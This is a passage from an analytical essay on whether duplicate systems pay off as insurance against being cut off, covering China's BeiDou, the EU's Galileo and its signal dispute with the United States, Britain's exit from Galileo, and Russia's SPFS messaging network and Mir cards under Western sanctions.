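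China has not published full accounts for the programme. The journalists Bruce Einhorn and Dong Lyu, whom Sewall and colleagues cite, called it a $9 billion system. If that covers everything from 1994 to 2020, which is uncertain, China spent about $330 million a year, some 30 per cent less than Russia spent on GLONASS. With a 5 per cent yearly chance of a cutoff and a perfect replacement, access to GPS would have to be worth

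$330 million / 0.05 = $6.6 billion a year

to China for the duplicate to pay for itself as insurance. Today it almost certainly is. Sewall and colleagues cite an estimate by NIST that the loss of GPS could cost the United States up to $1 billion a day, and a tenth of that would cost China more than $36 billion over a year.

However, China made the main decisions much earlier, when far fewer of its people and firms used satellite navigation. The industry's output was only $11.8 billion in 2012, and output overstates the value of access to GPS because it includes the price of devices and services. In 1994 or 2004, protecting civilian users against the loss of GPS would have been a weak reason on its own for the spending. The government was also counting on military use and on the growth of an industry that barely existed.

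### Receiving BeiDou and relying on it

China's satellite navigation sector had an output of 629 billion yuan ($91.9 billion) in 2025, 9.24 per cent more than in 2024, according to Xinhua's *China's satellite navigation industry reports growth in 2025* (2026). The figure comes from the industry's own association, which also gives a total of 1.33 trillion yuan for the "BeiDou industry". GPS World's *China’s BeiDou-charged navigation industry reached $195B in 2025* shows that this larger total includes satellite imagery, mapping systems, mobile communications and indoor positioning. Even the smaller figure is a poor measure of what BeiDou has added, because many of the same firms could do the same business with GPS. In 2024, chips, equipment, software, data and infrastructure made up only 170 billion yuan of the sector's 576 billion.

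At the end of 2025, nearly 1.4 billion phones in China, about 98 per cent of the total, could receive BeiDou, as could more than 160 million wearable devices. Xinhua's *China sees satellite navigation industry output growth in 2024* (2025) gave a figure of about 288 million phones for the year before. That figure probably counted only phones sold in 2024, because so many people can't have replaced their phones in one year. In the first half of 2026, more than 98 per cent of the 133 million smartphones shipped in China supported BeiDou (Tang and Zhou, *Domestic cell phone shipments Exceeded 98% in the First Half*, 2026).

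As with GLONASS, these numbers measure reception rather than reliance. A user relies on a system only if something important stops, or gets much worse, when its signal disappears. Most phones that receive BeiDou also receive GPS. Chinese farmers' early navigation terminals also combined the two systems, a Chinese official says in SpaceNews' *Chinese Move Could Accelerate Trend Toward Building Navigation Gear for Multiconstellation Reception*. Sewall and colleagues could not confirm whether Chinese-made receivers can give priority to BeiDou. The phone figures do show that China's replacement share for ordinary positioning is high.

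Shared bicycles and scooters may be a better example of reliance on BeiDou. Tang and Zhou report that by mid-2026 more than 14 million of them, over 90 per cent of the Chinese fleet, had "standalone" BeiDou positioning. If "standalone" means that the devices use no other system, their operators now depend on their own government instead of the United States.

Outside China, the clearest shift from GPS to BeiDou has been in military use. China reportedly gave Pakistan access to BeiDou's military signal in December 2018, for use by missiles, ships and aircraft. Indian sources claim that Pakistan now uses BeiDou for all military and civilian purposes, but India is Pakistan's main rival and not the best source, and Pakistani phones presumably still receive GPS. Saudi Arabia's consultative assembly approved a draft memorandum on military use in 2019, but there is little public evidence of what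 followed.

The evidence that Iran has moved from GPS to BeiDou is weaker than its quarrel with the United States might suggest. Iran and China signed a partnership agreement in March 2021, and Chinese military sources then claimed that Iran had access to BeiDou's military signal. Sewall and colleagues report this claim but cite no Iranian confirmation. Even if Iran has access, it may not have converted its weapons, which requires new receivers and testing, or stopped using GPS.

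### New dependence on China

A state that switches to BeiDou to escape American control could be cut off by China instead. For ordinary positioning, this risk is minor as long as receivers also use other systems. Sewall and colleagues worry more about the equipment China sells along with the signal.

More BeiDou satellites than GPS satellites are in view from much of Asia and Africa. China adds to this advantage by building reference stations. Each station compares its precisely known position with the one it calculates from the satellites, then sends the difference to nearby receivers as a correction, which can reduce their errors to centimetres. China has reportedly supplied stations to eleven countries in sub-Saharan Africa. Chinese firms can then sell train control systems, ports or driverless vehicles that need this accuracy, often with subsidised loans. Over time, local engineers learn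 Chinese equipment and local rules follow Chinese standards, until switching to another supplier becomes very expensive. Sewall and colleagues quote one expert who thinks the recipients might find it "almost impossible to separate themselves" from China, whoever governs them.

BeiDou also still carries two-way messages, as its first generation did. Users of the service must send a signal, which lets the operator locate them, and more than 50,000 Chinese fishing boats have sets that send such signals. This creates the panopticon effect that ordinary satellite navigation lacks. Mass surveillance is impractical for now because the messages are small, users need special receivers and the system has limited capacity. However, Huawei has put the feature in a phone, and more satellites in low orbits could raise the capacity.

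Sewall and colleagues call their analysis of these security threats speculative, and they record no case in which China has withheld BeiDou from anyone. Their argument is also more about railways and power grids than about navigation. Reference stations usually observe all four global systems, so a country could in principle use the same stations to correct GPS. It could also take over the stations, though not the satellites, because the stations are on its own soil. Replacing a whole railway signalling system would be much harder if the Chinese supplier stopped maintaining it. China has used trade to punish other countries, including Australia and South Korea, often enough to make this a reasonable worry.

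### BeiDou as a backup for the United States

In *A Signal Point of Failure*, Jesse Humpal (2025) proposes that American power grids, banks and telephone networks should receive BeiDou signals as well as GPS. They depend on GPS for exact time, and the United States has no comprehensive backup on the ground. Humpal, an American Air Force officer, worked on infrastructure at the National Security Council under President Joe Biden. The idea gained some support within the government, but Biden's term ended before a wider group of agencies could review it.

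Adding BeiDou as a backup to GPS in the United States would be cheap. Many American phones already receive BeiDou, even though the rules of the Federal Communications Commission explicitly allow only GPS and Galileo signals. Infrastructure operators would need new software or a standard replacement module, and the Commission would have to approve the signal, as it did for Galileo in 2018 after a five-year process. In the insurance formula, the yearly cost k is so low that even a small chance of losing GPS could justify the spending. China could not use the civilian signal to watch American users.

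Humpal also claims that the arrangement would deter China from attacking GPS, since American infrastructure could keep running on BeiDou. This is the weakest part of his case, because China would control the backup. He replies that cutting off the United States would damage BeiDou's reputation and invite retaliation, but a government that had already decided to attack American satellites would probably accept both. Jamming could also affect the backup, because BeiDou transmits in some of the frequency bands used by both GPS and Galileo. Humpal points out that a jammer aimed at GPS can also block Galileo because those two systems share bands.

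False signals are easier to guard against, but this requires a third system, such as Galileo, because a receiver that compares only GPS and BeiDou can detect that they disagree but not which one is wrong. With that precaution, BeiDou would be a useful backup if GPS failed because of a technical fault or a cyberattack by someone other than China, but in a war with China, the United States would need a backup that China could not switch off.

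## Galileo: a duplicate built by allies

The members of the European Union had weaker reasons than China or the Soviet Union to avoid relying on an American military system. Most belonged to NATO, their armed forces could generally use the protected GPS signal by agreement with the United States, and anyone in Europe could use the civilian signal for free. They still built their own system, Galileo, and it cost far more than planned.

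The European Commission, the EU's executive, first proposed in 1994 that Europe take up satellite navigation. The first stage was EGNOS, in which ground stations check the GPS signals over Europe and geostationary satellites send out corrections. EGNOS makes GPS more accurate but is no help if GPS stops. Galileo was the second stage, a constellation of 30 satellites under civilian control. EU governments approved preliminary studies for it in 1999 and its development in March 2002.

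### Reasons for a second system

The European Court of Auditors' *The Management of the Galileo Programme's Development and Validation Phase* (2009) lists three motives for Galileo. Europe wanted to show that it could navigate independently, expected economic benefits, and wanted the most advanced system in the world.

*The Galileo satellite system and its security implications* (Lindström and Gasparini, 2003) sets out the Commission's complaints about GPS, which were also practical. Accuracy varied, coverage was poor in the far north, and GPS alone covered only half of urban areas, a share Galileo would help raise to 95 per cent. GPS might also fail, or the United States might switch it off. One estimate put the cost to European economies at €130 million to €500 million a day.

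Lindström and Gasparini were not persuaded that these complaints justified a new system. The United States already planned better civilian signals, and receivers that combined GPS with a restored GLONASS would technically have met Europe's civilian needs. A deliberate shutdown was also unlikely, since it would damage the American economy. Lewis (2004), in *Galileo and GPS*, saw no chance that the United States would cut Europe off. He writes that most Americans could not believe the stated motive, so they suspected that the Europeans really wanted a commercial advantage or some control over American military operations.

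The insurance formula shows how much depends on the kind of cutoff a government has in mind. In 2000 the Commission expected Galileo to cost €3.33 billion to build and €220 million a year to run. Spread over 20 years, that is about €390 million a year. A year without GPS would cost at least 365 × €130 million, or €47 billion. If Galileo could replace GPS completely, it would therefore pay for itself at a yearly risk of

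€0.39 billion / €47 billion = 0.8 per cent.

A government could accept that figure without much distrust of Washington. But a year-long cutoff was hard to imagine. If the cutoff lasted a month, the loss would be about €3.9 billion and the risk would have to be 10 per cent a year, which is high for a cutoff by an ally.

American behaviour offered only modest support for the fear. After the 1991 Gulf War, every civilian user in Europe had to put up with a degraded signal for the rest of the decade. This is a better example than the one in Hein's *Inside Galileo*, which says the United States degraded the civilian signal during the war itself. By the usual account, the United States turned off Selective Availability, the deliberate degradation of that signal, for the war because its troops were short of military receivers and were using civilian ones.

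Europe had political reasons to build Galileo even if the United States was unlikely to cut off access to GPS. According to Lewis, a 2000 report on European space strategy concluded that Europe should not depend on outsiders for space infrastructure of strategic or commercial importance. Lindström and Gasparini expected an independent system to give Europeans more weight in negotiations with the United States and make it easier for them to launch military operations without American participation.

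Europe gained some of this bargaining power before it had launched any Galileo satellites. The United States had promised to end Selective Availability by 2006 and did so in 2000, which Lewis attributes partly to the threat of Galileo. Hein, who represented Germany in studies of Galileo and later worked on it at the European Space Agency (ESA), recalls an American colleague calling Europe's decision the best investment ever made in GPS. A credible plan for a duplicate can therefore lead the controller to improve its service. Here the improvement also weakened the argument for completing Galileo.

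### Industry and the inflated forecasts

Galileo was also an industrial policy. The European space sector employed about 30,000 people, and the Commission predicted that Galileo would create 100,000 skilled jobs and a market worth €10 billion a year. Governments competed for the work. Germany and Italy argued over who would lead the project, and their dispute held up ESA's share of the money. By March 2003 they seemed to have agreed that Germany would fund and receive about a fifth of the work and Italy about 16 per cent.

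The EU wanted private investors to pay at least two-thirds of the cost of deployment, so it had to show that someone could make money from Galileo. Lindström and Gasparini compare three forecasts of the operator's income, in millions of euros:

| Study | 2010 | 2015 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PricewaterhouseCoopers | 66 | 370 | 515 |
| GEMINUS | 75 | 185 | 380 |
| GALA | 55 | 155 | 414 |

Galileo's income was to come from royalties on chips and fees for encrypted signals, although GPS was free. PricewaterhouseCoopers calculated that the project's benefits would be 4.6 times its costs, but it based this ratio on savings in air and sea navigation, most of which would go to airlines and shipping companies rather than to Galileo's operator. The Independent's *US general fuels rift over Galileo satellite* reports that Britain, Germany and the Netherlands argued that the project would never break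 even. They could therefore make this argument without disputing that society might gain.

Even careful readers confused the operator's income with benefits to others. Lewis cites the PricewaterhouseCoopers study as showing that Galileo would yield about $13 billion by 2020, and concludes that the operator could expect a comfortable profit. But if the operator's income grew steadily between the years in the table, it would total only about €3.6 billion by 2020, so most of the $13 billion was probably benefit to others.

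Hein writes that the economic forecasts "owed more to political necessity than to rigorous analysis". He considers only two of the official reasons sound: breaking the GPS monopoly and gaining technological leadership. Because he spent decades on the programme, his criticism of its forecasts is more convincing than his defence of its purpose. The outcome supports that criticism, since Galileo now charges nobody for its services and so earns none of the operator income that all three studies predicted.

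### American resistance

On 1 December 2001, US deputy secretary of defense Paul Wolfowitz wrote to his European counterparts about Galileo, which EU transport ministers were to discuss on 7 December. AFP's *US Warns EU Above Galileo's Possible Military Conflicts* (2001) quotes the copy addressed to the Belgian minister. Wolfowitz objected to any Galileo signal in the frequencies of M-code, the new military signal planned for GPS, because the overlap would make it harder to deny satellite navigation to an enemy in a conflict while protecting GPS. He asked the defence ministers to pass this on to their transport colleagues before the meeting.

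Accounts differ on how much Wolfowitz was asking for. Lindström and Gasparini write that he recommended against deploying Galileo at all. The Independent, which wrongly names his superior Donald Rumsfeld as the writer, also took the letter as an apparent attempt to block the project. The passages AFP quotes are milder. In one, Wolfowitz wrote that "acceptable solutions can be found". General Richard Myers, the most senior American officer, likewise said the frequencies were the only issue.

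The transport ministers failed to agree on 7 December, and EU leaders then postponed the decision until March. Loyola de Palacio, the European commissioner for transport, complained of American pressure, which she said had grown since the 11 September attacks. The letter may not have caused the delay, because Britain, Germany and the Netherlands already had doubts about the money. The French president, Jacques Chirac, warned that Europeans risked "vassal status" if they gave up Galileo and other space projects.

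The ministers approved Galileo in March 2002, less than four months after the letter. Lewis thinks the American approach may have backfired. The Pentagon appealed to European defence ministries as if they had the Pentagon's influence over civilian policy, which most of them lack, and the appeal looked heavy-handed. It also strengthened Chirac's argument, because trying to stop Europe from owning a navigation system made it easier to present the United States as an ally that might some day withdraw GPS.

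American officials first argued that a modernised GPS made Galileo unnecessary, then proposed making Galileo a subordinate part of GPS. In 2003 they accepted that they could not stop the Europeans and turned to making the two systems compatible.

### The overlapping signals

Most of the dispute was about a narrow band of radio frequencies centred on 1575.42 MHz, where GPS already broadcast its civilian signal. That signal is strongest in the middle of the band. M-code's designers moved its power into two humps, one on each side of the middle, using a technique called binary offset carrier (BOC). In a BOC(m, n) signal, the humps peak m × 1.023 MHz from the centre of the band, and each extends n × 1.023 MHz on either side of its peak. M-code is BOC(10, 5), so its humps peak 10.23 MHz from the centre.

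This separation meant the United States could jam the middle of the band over a battlefield, so that the enemy lost the civilian signal while American forces still navigated by the two humps.

The Commission planned to use BOC(10, 5) as well, for Galileo's encrypted government signal, the Public Regulated Service. In normal conditions the two signals could have shared the frequencies, because each carries its own code and a receiver picks out the code it knows. Noise from a jammer affects them both, however. Whether a receiver can use a signal depends on the ratio

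C / (N + J)

where C is the power of the signal, N the natural noise and J the jammer's noise in the frequencies that the signal occupies. For two signals of similar strength in the same frequencies, J is the same, and a jammer strong enough to drown one will also drown the other. If an enemy got hold of Galileo's encrypted receivers, the United States would have had to leave them working or disable its own.

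The Commission replied that the band was crowded, that BOC(10, 5) performed best, and that no country owned the frequencies under international rules. It also promised strict control of the receivers. The United States had a weak case for insisting on perfect control, since it had given a dozen countries outside NATO and various civilian agencies some access to its own military code. But Lindström and Gasparini add that the Europeans were more concerned with keeping the United States from jamming their encrypted signal on its own. The overlap that alarmed the Pentagon therefore helped protect Europe's signal. China later planned to overlap both the American and European signals with BeiDou.

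The two sides initialled an agreement in May 2004 and signed it in June. The annex, printed in the European Commission's *Proposal for a Decision of the Council* (2004), moved the encrypted Galileo signal further out:

| Signal | Type | Distance of humps from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Galileo's civilian signals and a future civilian GPS signal | BOC(1, 1) | 1.023 MHz |
| GPS M-code | BOC(10, 5) | 10.23 MHz |
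| Galileo's encrypted signal, as first planned | BOC(10, 5) | 10.23 MHz |
| Galileo's encrypted signal, as agreed | BOC(15, 2.5) | 15.345 MHz |

The new humps still touch the edges of the old ones, but the numbers fit together neatly. A BOC signal has no power at certain distances from its humps, which are multiples of n × 1.023 MHz. For M-code, one of these gaps is at

10.23 + 5.115 = 15.345 MHz,

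exactly where the Galileo hump is centred. For the Galileo signal, one is at

15.345 − 2 × 2.5575 = 10.23 MHz,

where the M-code hump is. A jammer can therefore concentrate its noise on one signal and largely spare the other.

Europe gave up its protection against American jamming in return for American acceptance of an independent Galileo. Both sides also promised not to disrupt civilian signals unduly, but the agreement's ban on interference between the systems does not apply in areas of military operations. If either side wants to change its signals, it must notify the other, which has three months to raise security concerns and force consultations. The United States kept some influence over a system that Europe had designed for independence, and Europe gained the same right over GPS. A common civilian signal also made it easier to build one receiver for both systems.

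### Cost and delay

The European Court of Auditors compares the plan of 2000 with estimates from after the collapse of the private financing in 2007:

| | Plan of 2000 | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | €80m | €80m |
| Development and testing | €1,100m | €2,100m |
| Deployment | €2,150m | €3,400m |
| Total | €3,330m | €5,580m |
| Paid by the public | €1,800m | all of it |
| Target date | 2008 | 2013 |

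The private financing failed because investors could not judge the risks they were asked to accept. Nobody knew what customers would pay for when GPS was free. The winning company would also have had to operate satellites that ESA had designed and take responsibility for any design faults. No insurance existed for claims by people harmed by a Galileo failure. Two groups of companies competed for the contract until 2005, when they merged and left the EU with a single bidder. The Commission had never calculated what Galileo would cost if the public sector bought it outright, so it could not tell whether the bid was good value. The EU abandoned the negotiations in early 2007 and took on the whole cost.

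In the second half of 2005 some member states, pursuing national interests, blocked both the negotiations and the technical work because they disagreed about where to put the headquarters and control centres. The settlement gave Galileo two full control centres, run jointly by Germany and Italy, instead of one centre and a backup. The dispute and its settlement delayed the programme by four and a half months and added €103 million to its cost. The budget had no explicit reserve for such overruns, although space programmes typically need one of 10 to 40 per cent, and it omitted €120 million of security requirements.

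Galileo also missed the revised date. Its first services began in December 2016, eight years later than originally planned, according to Inside GNSS's *European Court of Auditors Says Galileo Should Try Harder*. ITS International's *Europe's satellite projects late and over budget* reports that French auditors expected a total cost of US$11 billion and completion in 2021.

Agence Europe's *European Commission satisfied with EU space programme* puts the EU's current space budget, for 2021 to 2027, at almost €15 billion, but this also pays for Earth observation and other projects. The regulation behind the budget assigns €9.0 billion to Galileo and EGNOS together, or about €1.3 billion a year. That is nearly six times the yearly running cost the Commission forecast in 2000, although it also pays for a second generation of satellites. At €1.3 billion a year, and with the same daily loss of €130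 million, Galileo would pay for itself as insurance only if the risk of a year-long cutoff were at least 2.7 per cent a year.

### Devices and dependence

More than 4.5 billion devices can now receive Galileo, according to the EU's own space website. As with GLONASS and BeiDou, the count includes devices that can receive the signal whether or not they rely on it, and the EU acknowledges on the site that most use Galileo together with GPS and other systems. Many of the devices also belong to people outside Europe who have no reason to fear an American cutoff.

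A better test came in July 2019, when a fault on the ground interrupted Galileo's services for about a week. Most phone users would not have noticed, because their phones continued with GPS. Today, most phones should also be able to continue with Galileo if GPS failed, so Europe's replacement share for ordinary positioning is high. Replacement is less certain for the receivers that supply exact time to power grids, banks and telephone networks, because some may work only with GPS. The count of devices does not measure this dependence. According to the EU, about 10 per cent of its economy depends on satellite navigation, but this figure covers all systems and does not show how much would survive on Galileo alone.

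The EU's auditors were also cautious when they returned to the subject in 2021. They found that Galileo had made good progress in phones and cars, but that GPS still had a strong market position. The Commission had set no clear targets for the benefits it wanted from its space programmes, and nobody knew how large they were.

### The encrypted service

For a government that fears exclusion, the encrypted signal is the most important part of Galileo. An ordinary receiver can switch to Russian or Chinese satellites if GPS is unavailable, but European forces could hardly rely on those in a war. The encrypted service is meant to keep working when Europe shuts off or jams the open signals, and it resists jamming and false signals better than the open signals do.

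Hein writes that many European armed forces at first considered the service superfluous because they already had access to the American military signal. The EU had also promised a civilian system. It named police, customs and border guards among the intended users but avoided naming the military. It described Galileo as a civil system, under civil control, that the military may use. The EU now openly advertises the service for troop coordination and weapon systems.

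There is little public evidence of how widely governments use the encrypted service. The 2021 audit did not examine the question, according to the Council of the European Union's *Council Conclusions on the Special Report No 07/2021* (2021). Hein doubts that the encryption is worth its cost, because he says a receiver can track the signal without the access code. Every member state has its own costly system for managing the keys. If European forces have not bought receivers and trained with them, the service would help little in the first months after a loss of the American signal, even if the satellites worked well.

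### Satellites and launchers in 2026

The 33rd and 34th Galileo satellites entered service in July 2026, according to ESA's *Two new Galileo satellites enter service* (2026). ESA still has four first-generation satellites to launch and plans to send up the next two at the end of the year. SatNews' *ESA Orders Four Additional Galileo Second Generation Satellites From Airbus and Thales* (2026) reports an order for four more second-generation satellites, which will have better clocks and links between satellites.

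Access to rockets has been a weak point for Galileo. ESA has launched its satellites on the Russian Soyuz, the European Ariane 5 and Ariane 6, and the American Falcon 9. Europe had developed Ariane partly to avoid relying on American launches. But Russia withdrew Soyuz from Europe's launch site after invading Ukraine in 2022, Ariane 5 retired in 2023, and Ariane 6 was years late. In 2024 the EU therefore paid SpaceX to launch four Galileo satellites from Florida, relying on an American company to maintain a system that Europe had built to escape dependence on the United States.

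The latest satellites went up on an Ariane 6 in December 2025. *Ariane 6 Turbopump Anomaly Delays Launch Cadence* (SatNews, 2026) reports that a pump fault limited the rocket to six flights in 2026. It completed its tenth flight in November, and the next should follow on 17 December (Parsonson, 2026, *Arianespace Completes 10th Ariane 6 Flight With Next Expected on 17 December*). That would be the sixth of the year, so it will presumably carry the Galileo satellites.

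American rockets may also be harder to count on than they were in 2024. In September 2026 SpaceX and other American companies withdrew from a space summit in Paris after the White House intervened, as SatNews reports. The quarrel concerned European rules for satellite operators, and there is no sign that the United States has refused to launch Galileo. Like the Western embargo on parts for GLONASS, a refusal would do little harm at first. With 30 satellites that last ten years each, as the original plan assumed, Galileo needs

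30 / 10 = 3 replacements a year,

or three launches every two years at two satellites per rocket. Ariane 6 can manage that by itself if it flies reliably. The danger would come from another long grounding at a time when the United States was also unwilling to help.

### Britain's exclusion

Britain doubted Galileo's finances in 2001 but later became an important member of the programme. British ministers put their country's contribution at £1.2 billion. Surrey Satellite Technology, a British firm, built the navigation equipment for most of the satellites, and an Airbus site in Portsmouth worked on the ground control system.

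After Britain voted in 2016 to leave the EU, the Commission applied rules, which Britain had helped to make, that barred firms from non-member states from sensitive work on Galileo's encrypted service. Non-members could negotiate access to the signal but could not help design its security. In January 2018 the EU decided to move a backup security centre from southern England to Spain. Airbus later said it would move its Galileo work from Portsmouth to the continent.

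The British government argued that its armed forces could not rely on a signal whose security it could not check. In a technical note of May 2018, it also warned that excluding British firms could delay Galileo by up to three years and cost the EU an extra €1 billion. The EU did not give way. It had treated China similarly in 2006, but Britain was a close ally that had paid for the system as a full member. The Commission held that access to the most sensitive work depended on membership, not on past payment or friendship. An exception would also have given a departing member a benefit that other non-members lacked.

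Britain then considered building its own duplicate of Galileo. In August 2018 the government set aside £92 million to study a British satellite navigation system, and at the end of November the prime minister, Theresa May, announced that Britain would not use Galileo for defence or critical infrastructure. Cost estimates for a British system ranged from £3 billion to £5 billion. The government cancelled the project in September 2020, after spending about £60 million on it, and said it would look at newer kinds of satellite technology instead. It had just agreed to invest $500 million in OneWeb, a bankrupt satellite internet company whose satellites were not designed for navigation.

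The price was probably decisive, because a British system would have added little protection. British phones, ships and cars could still receive Galileo's open signals as well as GPS. The armed forces still had the American military signal, so they would have needed a national system only if the United States had withdrawn that signal or GPS had failed. In the insurance formula, the chance of a cutoff and the value at risk were both small, while one country would have borne the cost instead of 27. Britain chose to keep relying on the American military signal, without Galileo's encrypted service as a backup.

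## SPFS: Russia's financial messaging system

Britain could drop its plans for a duplicate because it was unlikely to lose GPS, but Russian banks faced a much greater risk of losing SWIFT. When many of them lost access in 2022, the Bank of Russia, the country's central bank, already had its own messaging network, the System for Transfer of Financial Messages (SPFS in its Russian initials).

### The threat of 2014

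After Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014, British ministers and the European Parliament raised the idea of excluding Russian banks from SWIFT, as the EU had done to Iranian banks two years earlier. EU governments imposed other sanctions instead, but the Bank of Russia began testing SPFS before the end of the year.

The bank's governor, Elvira Nabiullina, told parliament in April 2022 that it had developed the system when the threat of a cutoff first appeared in 2014, according to TASS's *Some 52 entities from 12 states have joined Russian analogue of SWIFT*. The EU had excluded seven Russian banks weeks earlier, so she had an obvious interest in showing that she had prepared for it. But *Sanctions Risk for Foreign Financial Institutions that Join Russian Financial Messaging System* (2024), from the US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, which has no such interest, gives the same year and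 purpose.

Russia also had few of the other motives that governments have for building satellite navigation systems. A messaging network can't guide missiles, employs few people and brings little prestige. The threat of exclusion therefore explains SPFS better than it explains GLONASS, BeiDou or Galileo.

Russia moved slowly, though. SPFS became fully operational only in 2017, according to TASS's *Russian SWIFT counterpart already has 150 non-residents from 16 countries*, and parliament did not approve its cross-border use until March 2019. The central bank at first intended it only for users inside Russia.

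Starting with domestic payments was sensible. Russian banks also used SWIFT to send instructions to one another, so a sudden cutoff could have disrupted a payment between two firms in Moscow. The money for such a payment moved in roubles on the central bank's books, which no foreign government controlled. Only the messaging depended on a foreign system, and SPFS could replace that system completely for domestic payments.

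### The exclusions of 2022

Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. In March the EU barred SWIFT from serving seven Russian banks, including VTB, the country's second largest. In June it added three more, including Sberbank, the largest. It left many other Russian banks connected, including Gazprombank, through which European customers paid for Russian gas.

Payments inside Russia continued. SPFS had carried only about a fifth of the financial messages between Russian banks in 2020, so much of the traffic still had to move to it. But the network was ready, and the EU gave the first seven banks ten days' notice. SPFS later became mandatory for financial organisations in Russia, according to the analysis website Re: Russia.

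The EU has since widened the exclusion. More than 100 Russian banks are now under a ban that also covers financial messaging, according to the European Commission's *EU adopts 21st package of sanctions against Russia* (2026). Russia had 354 credit institutions at the start of 2025, so some are still outside the ban. Importers could often move their business to a bank that was still connected to SWIFT, so SPFS has never had to replace SWIFT for the whole country at once.

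### Mir and the card networks

Russia took similar steps for card payments after an actual, though small, cutoff. In March 2014 Visa and Mastercard stopped serving several Russian banks because of American sanctions. The government responded by setting up a National Payment Card System, and from 2015 it required Visa and Mastercard to send their domestic transactions through it. Russia launched its own card brand, Mir, in December 2015.

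Visa and Mastercard suspended their Russian operations in March 2022. Visa and Mastercard cards issued by Russian banks stopped working abroad but still worked in Russian shops, because a Russian company already processed those payments. The new processing centre therefore did more to prevent a breakdown than the new card brand did.

Mir has since taken over most of the market. At the start of 2025, 400.6 million of Russia's 515.8 million payment cards were Mir cards, according to the Bank of Russia's *National Payment System Oversight Results 2024* (2025). Mir cards accounted for two-thirds of card transactions. Old Visa and Mastercard cards presumably made up most of the rest.

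In September 2022 OFAC warned foreign banks about new agreements with Mir's operator, and Turkish banks soon stopped accepting Mir cards. In October 2025 the EU forbade its companies to deal with Mir or with Russia's instant payment system, according to the EEAS's *19th package of sanctions against Russia*. The Turkish banks' decision was a bad sign for SPFS, since a foreign bank will not use a Russian network if it stands to lose more valuable American business.

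### A payment to a foreign supplier

SPFS is useful only if the banks at either end have accounts with one another, as the Bank of Russia notes on its website. Suppose that a Russian importer owes a Turkish manufacturer for a machine, and that the EU has excluded the importer's bank from SWIFT:

1. The importer tells its bank to pay, and the bank debits the importer's rouble account. Western governments cannot stop this.
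2. The bank writes a message in SWIFT's own format, encrypts it with Russian software and sends it to the Bank of Russia, which passes it to the manufacturer's bank in Turkey. This works only if the Turkish bank has joined SPFS, and joining can bring sanctions on it.
3. The Turkish bank debits the account that the Russian bank keeps with it. If there is no such account, the payment stops here. If the price is in dollars, the Russian bank must first get dollars into the account, usually through a correspondent in New York, which will refuse to deal with a sanctioned bank.
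4. The Turkish bank credits the manufacturer.

SPFS changes only the second step. The importer could pay in lira, yuan or roubles to avoid New York, but the United States can still punish the Turkish bank for the third step. OFAC may sanction a foreign bank that handles a significant transaction for Russia's "military-industrial base". That category includes everyone on a long American list of sanctioned people and firms, among them many Russian banks. A Turkish compliance officer may therefore reject the payment even though Turkish law allows it and the message has arrived.

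### Fees and cost

Price does not deter users. A presentation by the Bank of Russia (2024) gives a fee of one rouble per message, or 0.8 roubles for a user that sends at least 500 a day, with free software and no subscription. A bank that sends 1,000 messages a day would pay

1,000 × ₽0.8 × 365 = ₽292,000 a year,

or roughly $4,000 at 2025 exchange rates. Joining takes more effort. A foreign bank has to supply translated and certified documents, collect Russian encryption software and lease a secure line from one of two Russian telecom companies. It can avoid most of this by going through another member, which then charges its own fees.

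There appears to be no public figure for what SPFS cost to build, but it must have been far less than a constellation of satellites. The insurance formula suggests how much Russia could reasonably have spent. Re: Russia puts the country's foreign trade at more than $700 billion a year. If losing SWIFT added 1 per cent to the cost of that trade, the network would be worth $7 billion a year to Russia. Suppose also that the yearly chance of a cutoff was 5 per cent and that SPFS could replace only a tenth of the value. It would then be worth

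0.05 × 0.1 × $7 billion = $35 million a year.

That is less than a tenth of what Russia spent on GLONASS, but it would probably pay for a lot of messaging software. These inputs are only illustrative, and they leave out the protection of domestic payments. Still, a duplicate system that replaces very little can be worth building if it is cheap enough.

### Who joined

The table combines central bank figures reported by the Russian news agencies TASS and Interfax. The end-2023 figures come from Interfax's *Central Bank of Russia* (2025), the 2024 total from TASS's *Participants from 24 countries connected to Bank of Russia’s Financial Messaging System*, and the last two rows from Interfax's *Number of SPFS Participants Fell to 573 Organisations in the First Half of the Year* (2026).

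| Date | All users | Foreign users | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | – | 52 | 12 |
| Early December 2023 | 550 | 150 | 16 |
| End of 2023 | 556 | 159 | 20 |
| End of 2024 | 584 | 177 | 24 |
| End of 2025 | 579 | – | – |
| Mid-2026 | 573 | – | – |

Foreign membership tripled in the twenty months after April 2022, with about five institutions joining each month. Only 18 joined in 2024. SPFS had about 400 Russian users by then, more than the number of Russian credit institutions, so further growth had to come mainly from abroad. Instead, total membership has fallen by 11 since the end of 2024, though some of the departures may be Russian banks that merged or closed.

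SPFS had 177 users outside Russia, less than 2 per cent of the number SWIFT had worldwide. They were concentrated in neighbouring and friendly countries. By February 2022 more than 20 Belarusian banks had joined, as had institutions from Armenia, Kazakhstan, Tajikistan, Kyrgyzstan and Cuba. This may be enough for a Russian firm that trades with Belarus, but one that buys machinery from a dozen countries would need many more banks to join.

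SPFS message traffic rose by 23 per cent in 2024 and fell by 11 per cent in 2025, which left it about 9 per cent above its 2023 level. The central bank attributed the fall to several large banks that temporarily moved their messages to its own payment system. If a few banks could move that many messages there, much of the traffic must be domestic, so the totals are a poor measure of how many international payments use SPFS.

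### Sanctions on the users

The Bank of Russia controls SPFS, so Western governments could not switch it off, but they could deter other banks from using it. In June 2024 the EU forbade European banks outside Russia to connect to SPFS, according to the European Commission's *EU adopts 14th package of sanctions against Russia* (2024). The ban did not cover European banks' subsidiaries in Russia, presumably because Russian rules required them to connect. The EU also gave itself the power to list banks in other countries for using SPFS and to bar European firms from dealing with them. The stated aim was to "contain the development" of the system, to which about 160 banks had connected, according to the European Commission's *Questions and Answers on the 14th package of restrictive measures against Russia*.

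The United States went further on 21 November 2024, when OFAC warned that it could sanction any foreign financial institution that had joined SPFS and would treat new members more aggressively. It also told other banks to be careful in dealing with members. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb notes that the United States sanctioned Gazprombank and more than 50 other Russian banks at the same time.

The effect on a foreign bank's decision is easy to work out. The bank gains from joining if

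B > q × L

where B is the yearly profit from the extra Russian business, q the chance each year that the bank suffers sanctions for joining, and L what it would lose from them. Suppose that SPFS would bring a Kazakh bank a profit of 2 a year, and that losing access to dollars and euros would cost it 60. Joining is then a mistake if q is above 2 / 60, or 3.3 per cent. The United States and the EU do not have to punish many banks to create that much risk. Each bank that stays out also lowers B for the rest, because they have fewer banks to pay through SPFS.

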